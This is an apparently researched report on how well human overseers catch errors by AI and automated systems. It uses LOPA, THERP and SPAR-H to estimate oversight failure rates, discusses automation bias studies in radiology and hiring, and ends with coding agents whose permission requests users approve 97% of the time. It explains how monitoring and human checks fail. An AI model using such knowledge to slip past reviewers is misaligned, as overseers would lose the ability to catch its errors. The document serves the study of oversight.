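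Facial recognition in Detroit shows how difficult oversight can be for the people required to provide it. The city's police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If investigators rejected nine in ten false matches and accepted every true one, they would still pursue about ten innocent people and four correctly identified suspects for every 100 matches. After a wrongful arrest, the chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators.

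Green would require government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing and then get approval from the public or an elected body before adopting it. The agency would have to show that the planned oversight works through experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners. Until it did, everyone should assume the oversight is ineffective. People should decide alone when a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, Green would leave most of the decision to the algorithm, because human intervention could make the results worse.

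Defenders of oversight reply that people catch failures nobody anticipated. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child-welfare staff some wrong risk scores, and a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the staff overrode many of them. Green acknowledges this result but cites other research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. The case also shows a limit of Green's proposal, since an experiment can include only the kinds of error its designers have imagined. An agency may reasonably keep a person to guard against other kinds, but it has no basis for claiming that this reduces risk by a particular amount.

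Another reply is that some decisions need a human whatever the error rate. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists accountability, dignity and justifying decisions among the roles a person may play, alongside correcting errors and taking over when a system breaks down. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* calls keeping a person involved "a moral decision" about responsibility. On this view, an asylum seeker is entitled to have a person hear the case even if software would make fewer mistakes. Green partly agrees, accepting that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context.

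This argument does not justify a token reviewer. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they can influence it, know enough about the situation and control their own actions. To oversee effectively, they must also intend to reduce the risk. An official who has 20 seconds per file and no real authority to depart from the score neither protects the asylum seeker nor makes the decision accountable. Crootof and colleagues themselves object to "carelessly placing a human in the loop" and want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system.

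Wherever safety depends on the overseer, the organisation should therefore have to prove that the oversight works, as Green argues. Engineers would not assume that an automatic shutdown cuts risk by a factor of 100 just because it is installed. If a system's risk is already tolerable without the overseer, the organisation can keep one for the sake of dignity or accountability without proving how many errors that person catches. It still has to check that the overseer does not add so many errors that the risk is no longer tolerable.

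### When a person is a suitable layer

Before counting on a person as a protection layer, an organisation can ask whether that person will be able to see the error, will have time to act, and can still prevent the harm by acting.

| Overseer | Is the error visible? | Is there time to act? | Can action still prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor watching a saw | Yes | No, a slip takes a fraction of a second | Not after contact |
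| Radiologist checking for missed bleeds | Yes, if they read the whole scan | Usually | Yes, while treatment can still help |
| Recruiter reviewing one rejected CV for sex discrimination | Rarely | Yes | Yes, until someone else gets the job |
| Reviewer of chatbot conversations about self-harm | Only if the monitoring flags them | Not before the user reads the reply | Sometimes, by alerting a contact |

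If any answer is no, the organisation should look higher in the hierarchy or change what the person sees and when. In the earlier recruitment example, the software passed 20% of men and 18% of equally qualified women. No single rejection reveals that gap, so even a conscientious recruiter who reads CVs one at a time will miss it. An analyst who compares pass rates across thousands of applicants can find it, and if the analyst reports before the interviews begin, the employer can still reconsider the rejected women.

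## Estimating how much risk a human overseer removes

A recruiter who reads CVs one at a time should get no credit for preventing discrimination that shows up only across thousands of applicants. A hospital should credit a radiologist who reads every scan with removing some risk, and it needs to know how much. Chemical companies have the same problem with the operators who respond to their alarms, and they usually address it with layers of protection analysis (LOPA).

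### Multiplying the layers

*LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) describes LOPA as a simplified method for estimating the risk of one accident scenario to within an order of magnitude. Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as a fault in the controls, and estimate how often it happens. They multiply that frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each protection layer. The result is the expected frequency of the accident with every layer in place, which they compare with a target.

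Suppose, with invented figures, that a control fault would overfill a petrol tank once in ten years. An alarm alerts the operator, who fails to stop the flow one time in ten. An automatic cut-off then fails one time in 100:

0.1 faults per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows per year

With credit for the operator, the estimate is one overflow in 10,000 years. If the company's target is the same, the design just meets it. Without that credit, the estimate rises to one overflow in 1,000 years, and the company has to buy a cut-off ten times as reliable or add another layer of protection. It therefore has a financial reason to claim a 0.1 probability of operator failure, whether or not its operators are that reliable.

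Regulators have seen many weak claims of this kind. After a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005, British fuel depots had to submit LOPA studies. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), written by an engineer who helped to assess the studies, describes their faults. Companies took error rates from sources that had little to do with the job. They rarely analysed the operator's task step by step, and some did the whole study at a desk without finding out how operators really worked.

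### When a person earns credit

Bridges and Clark give four conditions for crediting any protection layer, human or mechanical. The layer must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, capable of stopping the accident in time, maintained, and validated, meaning someone has shown that it achieves its claimed probability of failure on demand (PFD). The company must also document all this and audit it periodically.

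Independence is the hardest condition for a person to meet, because operators usually run the process as well as protect it. According to Chambers, the British regulator gives an operator no credit for reducing risk if they rely on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, use the same valve as another layer, or have other demands on their time. At Buncefield the tank's gauge had stuck, so the alarms that depended on it never sounded, and even more attentive operators would have seen a false reading.

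If one member of a work group makes the mistake that starts an accident, Bridges and Clark would give nobody else in the group credit for catching it, because people who work together come to trust each other. They apply the same rule to supervisors and usually to maintenance staff. A separate group can earn credit if it shares no staff with the first, has an incentive to find and report mistakes, and has audits showing that it checks independently.

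A capable operator must notice the problem, identify it, choose a response and complete it before the accident becomes unavoidable. Chambers shortens this to "detect – think – do" and complains that many claims cover only detection. The last step can be the slowest. Bridges and Clark mention hand-operated valves that take several people more than an hour to close, so an operator who understands the danger within a minute may still be too late.

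People lose skills they don't use, so human overseers need regular practice. One American nuclear plant sets aside about 60 hours a year for each operator, about 3% of their working time, to demonstrate responses to critical alarms.

Bridges and Clark describe validation drills at three chemical plants, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. Supervisors and engineers handed operators a card describing an alarm and timed their response. All 98 responses were correct and fast enough. If all the operators and alarms are alike, a failure rate above about 3% is unlikely. Bridges and Clark would double the rate to allow for the stress of a real emergency, which still leaves it below 10%. But each kind of alarm had only 5 to 12 tests, and an operator who fails 30% of the time would pass five tests in a row about one time in six. More importantly, the operators learned of each alarm from a card,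 so the drills could not measure how often they would fail to notice one.

### The usual figures for operators

HSE's guidance on control systems at chemical sites gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator will fail to take the correct action on demand in a well-designed system. A company may be able to claim a lower probability if it has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and monitors and reviews those arrangements. Even then, HSE does not expect a probability below 0.01.

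If a company claims a failure probability below 0.1, the alarm and the operator together become a safety-related system, which has to meet a safety integrity level. The guidance HSE cites calls for an alarm that is independent of the process controls, stays in view while it is active, and has a simple written response that the operator has practised. The company must also state the workload and performance it expects of the operator, and verify both.

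Bridges and Clark arrive at a similar figure. They would expect a PFD of about 0.05 at a plant that got everything right, from staffing to lighting, which few do, and they round it up to 0.1. They also normally require at least 20 minutes between the start of the problem and the last moment when action helps. Some companies accept five or ten minutes when the operator can do everything from the control room. Claiming a PFD of 0.01 usually requires more than 40 minutes and a detailed study by a specialist.

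Bridges and Clark reject some companies' view that a written procedure and a training programme are enough to justify assuming a 0.1 probability of human failure. Fatigue alone can multiply errors by up to 20, and a confusing interface can multiply them by ten or more.

An AI developer or a hospital should be even more careful about borrowing these figures, because they describe a person responding to an alarm. When a brain-scan tool misses a bleed, there is no alarm, and the radiologist sees an unflagged scan that looks the same as thousands of unflagged scans from healthy patients. The closest match to the chemical operator is a radiologist responding to a flag, but in that case the tool has worked.

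### Adjusting for time, stress, training and interface

Human reliability analysis is the study of how often people fail at a task and why. There are more than 40 methods, according to Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US nuclear regulator. One of the simplest, SPAR-H, starts from a basic error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. Analysts then multiply it by up to eight factors that describe the conditions. These are some of the multipliers for diagnosis:

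| Factor | Conditions that raise the error rate | Conditions that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate: × 10 | Extra time: × 0.1 |
| Stress | High: × 2; extreme: × 5 | None |
| Experience and training | Low: × 10 | High: × 0.5 |
| Interface | Poor: × 10; missing or misleading information: × 50 | Good: × 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Tired or ill: × 5 | None |

If there is not enough time for the task, the analyst assumes that the person will fail.

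Take an operator under high stress who has to diagnose a fault from a poor display. The error probability is 0.01 × 2 × 10, or 0.2. If there is also barely enough time, another factor of ten brings the result to 2, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for such cases, in which *p* is the basic probability and *M* is the product of the multipliers:

p × M / (p × (M − 1) + 1) = 0.01 × 200 / (0.01 × 199 + 1) ≈ 0.67

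The operator would misdiagnose the fault about two times in three. The analyst then estimates how often the operator would get the action wrong and combines the two estimates.

Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, warn analysts against counting one difficulty twice when they apply the multipliers. A complicated task takes longer, for example, but an analyst who has marked it down for complexity should also mark it down for lack of time only if the shortage is a separate problem. Whether time is short depends on the task, since ten minutes may be plenty for one diagnosis and far too little for another. People's performance also typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring.

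Such calculations are most useful for comparing designs. Bridges and Clark use a similar set of multipliers for a chemical tank that is overheating and could rupture. In the original design, a control-room operator sees the alarm and contacts a colleague outside, who turns on the water spray:

0.01 × 1.57 (rare alarm) × 6 (stress) × 5 (communication) × 0.1 (feedback) ≈ 0.047

They would round this up to 0.1. If the control-room operator can turn on the spray directly and check it on a video screen, the communication factor falls to 1 and the feedback factor to 0.05. This gives about 0.005, which they round up to 0.01. Neither figure yet includes an adjustment for general conditions at the site, such as fatigue. Removing the telephone call and showing the operator whether the action worked cuts the estimated chance that the human layer fails about tenfold, with no change in the operator's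 skill.

The absolute figures are much less reliable. Whaley and colleagues concede that analysts cannot sharply distinguish "nominal" from "extra" time, yet the choice between them changes the diagnosis estimate tenfold. The basic rates also come from work on nuclear plants, where trained crews respond to instruments, so they don't show how often a radiologist overlooks a faint bleed. Chambers adds that focusing on the number can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent the errors. A hospital could sensibly use the list of factors to decide what to fix, such as night shifts or a cluttered screen, but it should not take its PFD from the table.

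### Four conditions for effective AI oversight

Sterz and colleagues focus on the overseer and base their account of responsibility and effective oversight on four conditions. The definitions working group at the Dagstuhl seminar, whose report Langer and colleagues edited, named the same four.

- **Knowledge.** The overseer must recognise the risk and know which action would reduce it. This does not require perfect understanding. An overseer may be ignorant of how a neural network works and still know enough to reject a wrong result.
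- **Power.** Watching is not enough, and neither is a choice that makes no difference, such as a broken stop button or a correction that the organisation routinely ignores.
- **Self-control.** The overseer must be able to decide on an action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can prevent this. So can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, as might happen to someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles.
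- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer must want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has the knowledge, the power and the self-control, and uses them to do harm.

Bad intentions can also take less extreme forms. A recruitment manager who oversees software for fairness may also be responsible for inviting only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite applicants who look weaker on paper. Accountability can also discourage overrides, since an overseer who must file a report after each one may let a doubtful result stand to avoid explaining the decision.

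The conditions for effective oversight and the conditions for credit in LOPA exclude different people, as the brain-scan service shows:

| Condition | A radiologist it excludes |
|---|---|
| Credit: independent | One who looks only where the tool has highlighted something |
| Credit: capable in time | One who finds the bleed after treatment could have helped |
| Credit: maintained | One who trained on an earlier version of the tool and has not practised since |
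| Credit: validated | One whose miss rate nobody has measured |
| Oversight: knowledge | One who does not know that the tool often misses small bleeds |
| Oversight: power | One whose corrections never reach the ward |
| Oversight: self-control | One too exhausted to concentrate |
| Oversight: fitting intentions | One who approves scans quickly to earn a bonus for speed |

The two lists overlap most on capability, which requires both knowledge and power. Proper maintenance of a layer should include the hospital keeping its staff rested, which covers part of self-control. Intentions are largely missing from the engineers' list, although a reviewer, unlike a valve, may have a reason to approve scans quickly. The exception is the rule that people who check another group need an incentive to find its mistakes.

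Sterz and colleagues do not require independence or a measured failure rate. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective if they are effective enough for the context, but they leave open how much is enough. A conscientious, rested and well-trained radiologist with full authority could therefore meet all four of their conditions and still miss half of the tool's errors. The conditions are useful for finding out why oversight fails, and an organisation that cannot meet them should not claim any credit for oversight, but meeting them does not justify a particular estimate of how much risk oversight removes.

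The Dagstuhl group also described human oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation and as "highly interdependent with other safeguards". Multiplying the safeguards' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) may therefore be misleading, because it assumes that they fail independently. An overseer who depends on the AI system's explanations, the provider's instructions and an automatic alert can fail whenever one of them does.

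### When reviewers fail together

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of an AI system's errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. The share is higher if the second reviewer trusts the first or finds the same errors difficult.

The standard way to allow for this comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann developed for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. It has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine them into one. If *k* is the second reviewer's miss rate when working independently and *a* is the degree of dependence, then:

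chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed = a + (1 − a) × k

| Dependence | *a* | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

A second reviewer cuts the number of missed errors by a factor of ten if their judgment is independent of the first reviewer's, but by less than half if it is highly dependent on it.

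According to Yang and Park, the values of *a* for these levels never had a documented basis, and the THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from an experiment in which students started up a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of tasks, they found degrees of dependence between about 20% and 100%, all above THERP's moderate level.

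Those results are preliminary and probably too high for general use. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, so one more mistake would change the estimate greatly. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, and pairs without any would have lowered the range. Yang and Park used students because professional operators rarely made mistakes on the simulator. The experiment is still a reason to doubt that "moderate" is a cautious assumption.

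Specialists also disagree about what causes dependence. Whaley and colleagues attribute it to mindset, meaning that people form a wrong picture of the situation and keep it until new information corrects them. For analyses of whole tasks rather than single steps, Whaley and colleagues treat dependence as the exception and ask the analyst to justify it. They expect it when a checker stands beside a familiar, trusted colleague and does not work through a form. In a separate paper, Boring rejects the idea that one error simply leads to another and argues that errors occur together because the same conditions, such as stress, affect both tasks.

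The best remedy for a hospital depends on which of these explanations is correct. If the second radiologist misses a bleed because the first reported the scan as normal, hiding that report will help. If both miss it because they are tired, the hospital can give the second reading to someone on another shift. Neither measure helps if the bleed is too faint to see. Suppose 90% of bleeds are obvious to any radiologist and the other 10% are invisible to all of them. Every radiologist then misses the same 10%, even if they have never met. In THERP's terms this is complete dependence, and more readings would not find any more bleeds.

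The same reasoning applies to the AI tool and its overseer. Although separate, both may struggle with a small bleed in a blurred scan, which makes the scan a shared cause of failure. The tool can also make their errors dependent by influencing the person who checks it. Sterz and colleagues point out that when people see a system's result first, they tend to notice the evidence that fits it.

### A hospital with 2,000 bleeds a year

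A hypothetical hospital, larger than in the earlier examples, scans 20,000 patients a year, of whom 2,000 have a bleed. Before it bought an AI tool, its radiologists missed 40 of these bleeds a year, or 2%.

The tool flags 4,000 scans. They include 1,900 of the bleeds and 2,100 false alarms, and the tool misses the other 100 bleeds. The radiologists still read every scan. They wrongly dismiss 10 of the 1,900 correct flags, so the total depends on the share of the tool's 100 misses that they miss as well:

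missed bleeds = 10 + 100 × radiologists' PFD

| Radiologists' PFD on the tool's misses | Missed bleeds per year | Compared with 40 before |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 70% fewer |
| 10% | 20 | Half as many |
| 30% | 40 | The same |
| 50% | 60 | 50% more |

Oversight must therefore catch 70% of the tool's misses for the service to be as good as it was before, and 90% to halve the number of missed bleeds.

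The 2% figure would be right if the radiologists did as well on the tool's misses as they used to on all bleeds. There are two reasons to doubt that they would. The tool probably misses the harder cases, and bleeds are much rarer in the scans it leaves unflagged. One scan in ten used to show a bleed, but only one in 160 of the 16,000 unflagged scans does. A radiologist could read unflagged scans for days without finding anything, and might reasonably begin to read them faster.

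THERP's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Starting from 2%, the radiologists' PFD would be about 7% at low dependence on the tool, 16% at moderate dependence and 51% at high dependence. The hospital would miss about 17, 26 or 61 bleeds a year. Nobody has established which level applies to radiologists, so these figures only show how sensitive the total is to dependence. At low dependence the purchase would prevent more than half of the old misses, and at high dependence it would add half as many again. The level of dependence cannot be determined from the tool's accuracy alone.

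Suppose the hospital has also set a target of no more than 20 missed bleeds a year. If it uses the chemical industry's usual figure of 0.1, it meets the target exactly, but this figure is the most important number in the calculation and comes from people responding to alarms in that industry. If the true figure is 50%, the hospital misses three times as many bleeds as its target allows.

### Is a second reading worth the money?

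Take the worst case in the table, in which the radiologists miss half of the tool's misses and 60 bleeds go unreported. The hospital considers a second reading of all 16,000 unflagged scans at £15 each, or £240,000 a year. If the second radiologist also misses half, and independently, the reading recovers 25 of the 50 bleeds that the first one overlooked:

£240,000 / 25 = £9,600 per bleed

The total falls from 60 to 35.

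Under ALARP, the hospital may refuse this expense only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If one missed bleed in five causes a lasting injury, as in the earlier example, catching 25 missed bleeds prevents five injuries at a cost of £48,000 each. At the British regulator's 2003 value of about £207,000 per injury, the second reading is worth more than four times what it costs, so it would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test.

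It does not make the service tolerable by the hospital's standard, because 35 is still well above the target of 20. To reach 20 this way, the second radiologist would have to catch 80% of the bleeds the first missed.

The estimate of 25 also depends on independence, which is doubtful when both radiologists know that the tool found nothing:

| Dependence between the two readings | Bleeds recovered | Bleeds still missed | Cost per bleed recovered |
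|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25 | 35 | £9,600 |
| Moderate | About 21 | About 39 | About £11,200 |
| High | 12.5 | 47.5 | £19,200 |

Even at high dependence, preventing an injury costs £96,000, less than half the value of preventing it. The conclusion about cost is therefore fairly secure, even though nobody knows the degree of dependence. The conclusion about the target is also secure, because the hospital misses it in every row.

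At high dependence, the hospital would spend £240,000 a year and still miss more bleeds than the 40 it missed before it had the tool. If it switched the tool off and its radiologists went back to their old performance, it would miss 20 fewer bleeds and save the money. The tool might still be worth keeping if, for example, its flags bring urgent patients to treatment sooner, but the hospital would have to weigh that benefit against the extra misses.

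A cheaper option is to have the second radiologist reread only some of the unflagged scans. Rereading 4,000 would cost £60,000. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select the outputs most in need of review. But if the hospital selects scans by the tool's own scores, it will leave out any bleeds on the scans that the tool rated least likely to contain one.

The hospital could also show radiologists the AI's output only after they have reached their own judgement, an option that Sterz and colleagues discuss. They also report that making people think about a case for a while before deciding seems to partly reduce the system's influence, although people like such systems less. The radiologists already read every scan, so changing the order would take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save but would not require paying for 16,000 extra readings.

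If reading first lowered the radiologists' PFD on the tool's misses from 50% to 10%, the hospital would meet its target without a second reading. But it may not lower the PFD that far, because it cannot make a faint bleed easier to see. If most of the missed bleeds are faint, more careful radiologists will make little difference, and the hospital needs a better scanner or tool.

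## Testing whether human oversight works

The hospital's figures depend on whether its radiologists miss 10% or 50% of the AI tool's errors. The hospital can find out only by taking cases in which the tool was wrong and counting how many the radiologists corrected. Researchers have run such tests in medicine and programming, and most found that people miss far more than the 10% that chemical companies usually assume for their operators.

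### What to measure

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone often enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

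A test of error detection or synergy needs four measurements:

- the share of AI errors that the overseer catches, which is one minus the probability of failure on demand (PFD)
- the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides
- the time the overseer spends on each case
- the final results with and without oversight

Counting overrides doesn't show whether reviewers catch a system's errors. Suppose a benefits office's software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. Two officers each review all the claims and overturn 50 decisions. Their override counts would be the same even if one officer corrected all 50 errors and the other overturned only correct decisions.

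| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overturned | 50 | 50 |
| Software errors caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 5 of 950 (0.5%) | 45 of 950 (4.7%) |
| Wrong decisions after review | 10 | 90 |

Officer B looks just as active as Officer A but has nearly doubled the number of wrong decisions.

Overall accuracy barely separates a good reviewer from a careless one. Officer A ends with 99% of the claims right, and an officer who approved every claim unread would still end with 95%. The software's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

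The office also needs to know how well the software and the officers each decide alone. It can then compare the reviewed decisions with the software's own to see what the officers add, and with the officers' unaided decisions to see whether the software was worth buying.

### A seeded-error test, step by step

Airports already test baggage screeners with known errors. In threat image projection, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and the screener learns straight afterwards whether the weapon was real. A hospital could test its oversight of the brain-scan tool in a similar way:

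1. The hospital decides what counts as catching an error, for instance reporting the bleed in time for treatment, and sets the pass mark before it sees any results.
2. It collects old scans on which the tool really did miss a bleed and for which later scans or treatment established the truth. Artificial errors are a poorer choice because they may be easier to spot.
3. It removes the patients' names and slips the scans into the ordinary reading list with the tool's original output, about as often as the tool really makes such errors. The radiologists know that the hospital runs tests but not which scans belong to them.
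4. Someone outside the reading room keeps the list of seeded scans and withdraws each report before anybody acts on it.
5. Other radiologists, chosen at random, read the same scans without the tool. In a crossover design the groups swap after several weeks, so that each radiologist reads every scan both ways.
6. The hospital counts the errors caught and the correct outputs wrongly overridden, records the reading times, and compares night shifts with day shifts and small bleeds with large ones.

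### How many errors a test needs

If radiologists miss a share *p* of the tool's errors, the chance that they catch all of *n* seeded errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 10% and 30 errors:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

Radiologists who miss one error in ten would catch all 30 errors in a test only about 4% of the time. If a hospital's radiologists do catch all 30, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that their miss rate is below about 10%. Showing a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 errors, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In general, catching all of *n* errors rules out miss rates above about 3/*n* at that confidence level.

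Each miss makes the test longer:

| Miss rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A short test also fails many good overseers. A radiologist who misses only 5% of errors would catch all 30 about one time in five. The same radiologist would pass a test with 61 errors and two misses allowed about two times in five. A hospital that expects its staff to do only slightly better than the pass mark should plan a much longer test.

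The calculation assumes that the 30 errors are independent trials. Ten radiologists who each read the same three scans produce 30 readings but little evidence about any other scan.

The test takes even longer if the seeded errors are to be as rare as real ones. In the hospital example, one unflagged scan in 160 contained a bleed. At that rate, a test with 30 seeded errors would need 4,800 scans, and one with 300 would need 48,000, which is three years of the hospital's unflagged scans.

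### Why a test can give the wrong answer

The hospital could finish the test in days by putting an error into every fifth scan, but people are worse at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

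An unusual mix of cases also changes how experts judge. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. When the same images went through ordinary screening, radiologists had found 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the study, they found 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women, presumably because they expected to see cancer. With AI support, detection fell to 75% and correct clearances rose to 86%. The drop in detection is poor evidence that AI would make radiologists miss cancers in ordinary screening, where they are rarely so suspicious.

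People in an experiment may try harder than usual because they know a researcher is watching, or less hard because no patient depends on the answer. Most of the existing evidence has this problem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that research has only begun to examine how people oversee AI at work. Laboratory results are therefore more useful for identifying what makes oversight fail than for predicting a particular hospital's miss rate.

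### What happens when the AI is wrong

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring, uses earlier work on automation to define two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the system did not detect it, such as when a radiologist overlooks an unflagged bleed. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation, such as when a radiologist reports a bleed because of a false flag.

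Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital measured automation bias in a crossover study of knee scans. They had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals check 200 MRI cases for a torn ligament, once with an AI tool and once without, 14 days apart. They showed the clinicians examples of the tool's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the tool to 96.4% with it. But the researchers attributed 132 of the 290 errors made with the tool (45.5%) to automation bias. In these cases, clinicians were right on their own but wrong after seeing an incorrect AI diagnosis.

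The 45.5% is easy to misread. The tool also corrected 833 errors, about six for every one it appeared to cause. Some of the 132 were probably ordinary inconsistency, since in another 0.8% of the readings clinicians moved from a wrong answer to a right one even though the tool was wrong. The study's breakdown of results allows a more useful calculation:

| | Clinicians' error rate alone | Clinicians' error rate with the tool |
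|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong (about 730 readings) | 23% | 33% |
| Tool right (about 7,270 readings) | 12% | 0.7% |

As overseers, the clinicians had a PFD of about 33%, compared with an error rate of 23% on the same cases without the tool. In THERP's terms, that is close to moderate dependence. The pairing still achieved synergy, because its 96.4% accuracy beat both the clinicians alone and the tool alone, which was right about 91% of the time. So oversight can be well worth having even when it misses a third of the errors. However, the clinicians were poor judges of the tool's influence, as all those the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them.

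Other experiments found higher miss rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. As Sánchez points out, real tools make far fewer errors than this simulated one, so the size of the effect in routine screening is unknown.

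Omission errors matter most to the brain-scan service. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. If those figures held for brain scans, dependence would be close to THERP's high level, at which the hospital would miss more bleeds than before it bought the tool. The study cannot establish that dependence would be this high, because it had only ten readers and its cases were chosen to contain many errors, but its results make it unsafe to assume low dependence without a test.

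People also make these mistakes with advice from humans. The same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether researchers told them it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### A success in breast screening

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, so no woman received a result from the AI alone.

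| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis found that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings are a demanding measure because they include those that both the AI and the radiologists missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, but it did not show that the rate fell. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% as a reduction.

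The share of cancers found rose mainly because screening detected 76 more cancers. It would still have risen to 78% if later diagnoses had stayed at 93. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the two-year follow-up, and some might never have caused illness. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

MASAI is good evidence for this way of dividing the work, at least with experienced radiologists and the AI system tested. But it compared whole screening arrangements, so it cannot show how many of the AI's misses the radiologists caught.

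An earlier review of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), had less encouraging results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Pairing tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. MASAI does not contradict this, since nobody in the trial received a decision from the AI alone.

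In a trial of diagnostic reasoning with fifty physicians, the median score on difficult written cases was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians could use advice that was better than their own judgement, but it barely improved their scores.

### Recruitment, lending and bail

The evidence for human oversight is worse when the AI's error is discrimination. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with help from simulated AI systems. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor could still be swayed by them.

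In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Changing the system helped more than oversight did, because choices made with the fair system showed less gender bias. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

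In a 2019 experiment on bail, Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions under some conditions.

### Approving what coding agents do

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many ask for permission before they act, sometimes hundreds of times in one session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so the figure alone does not show carelessness.

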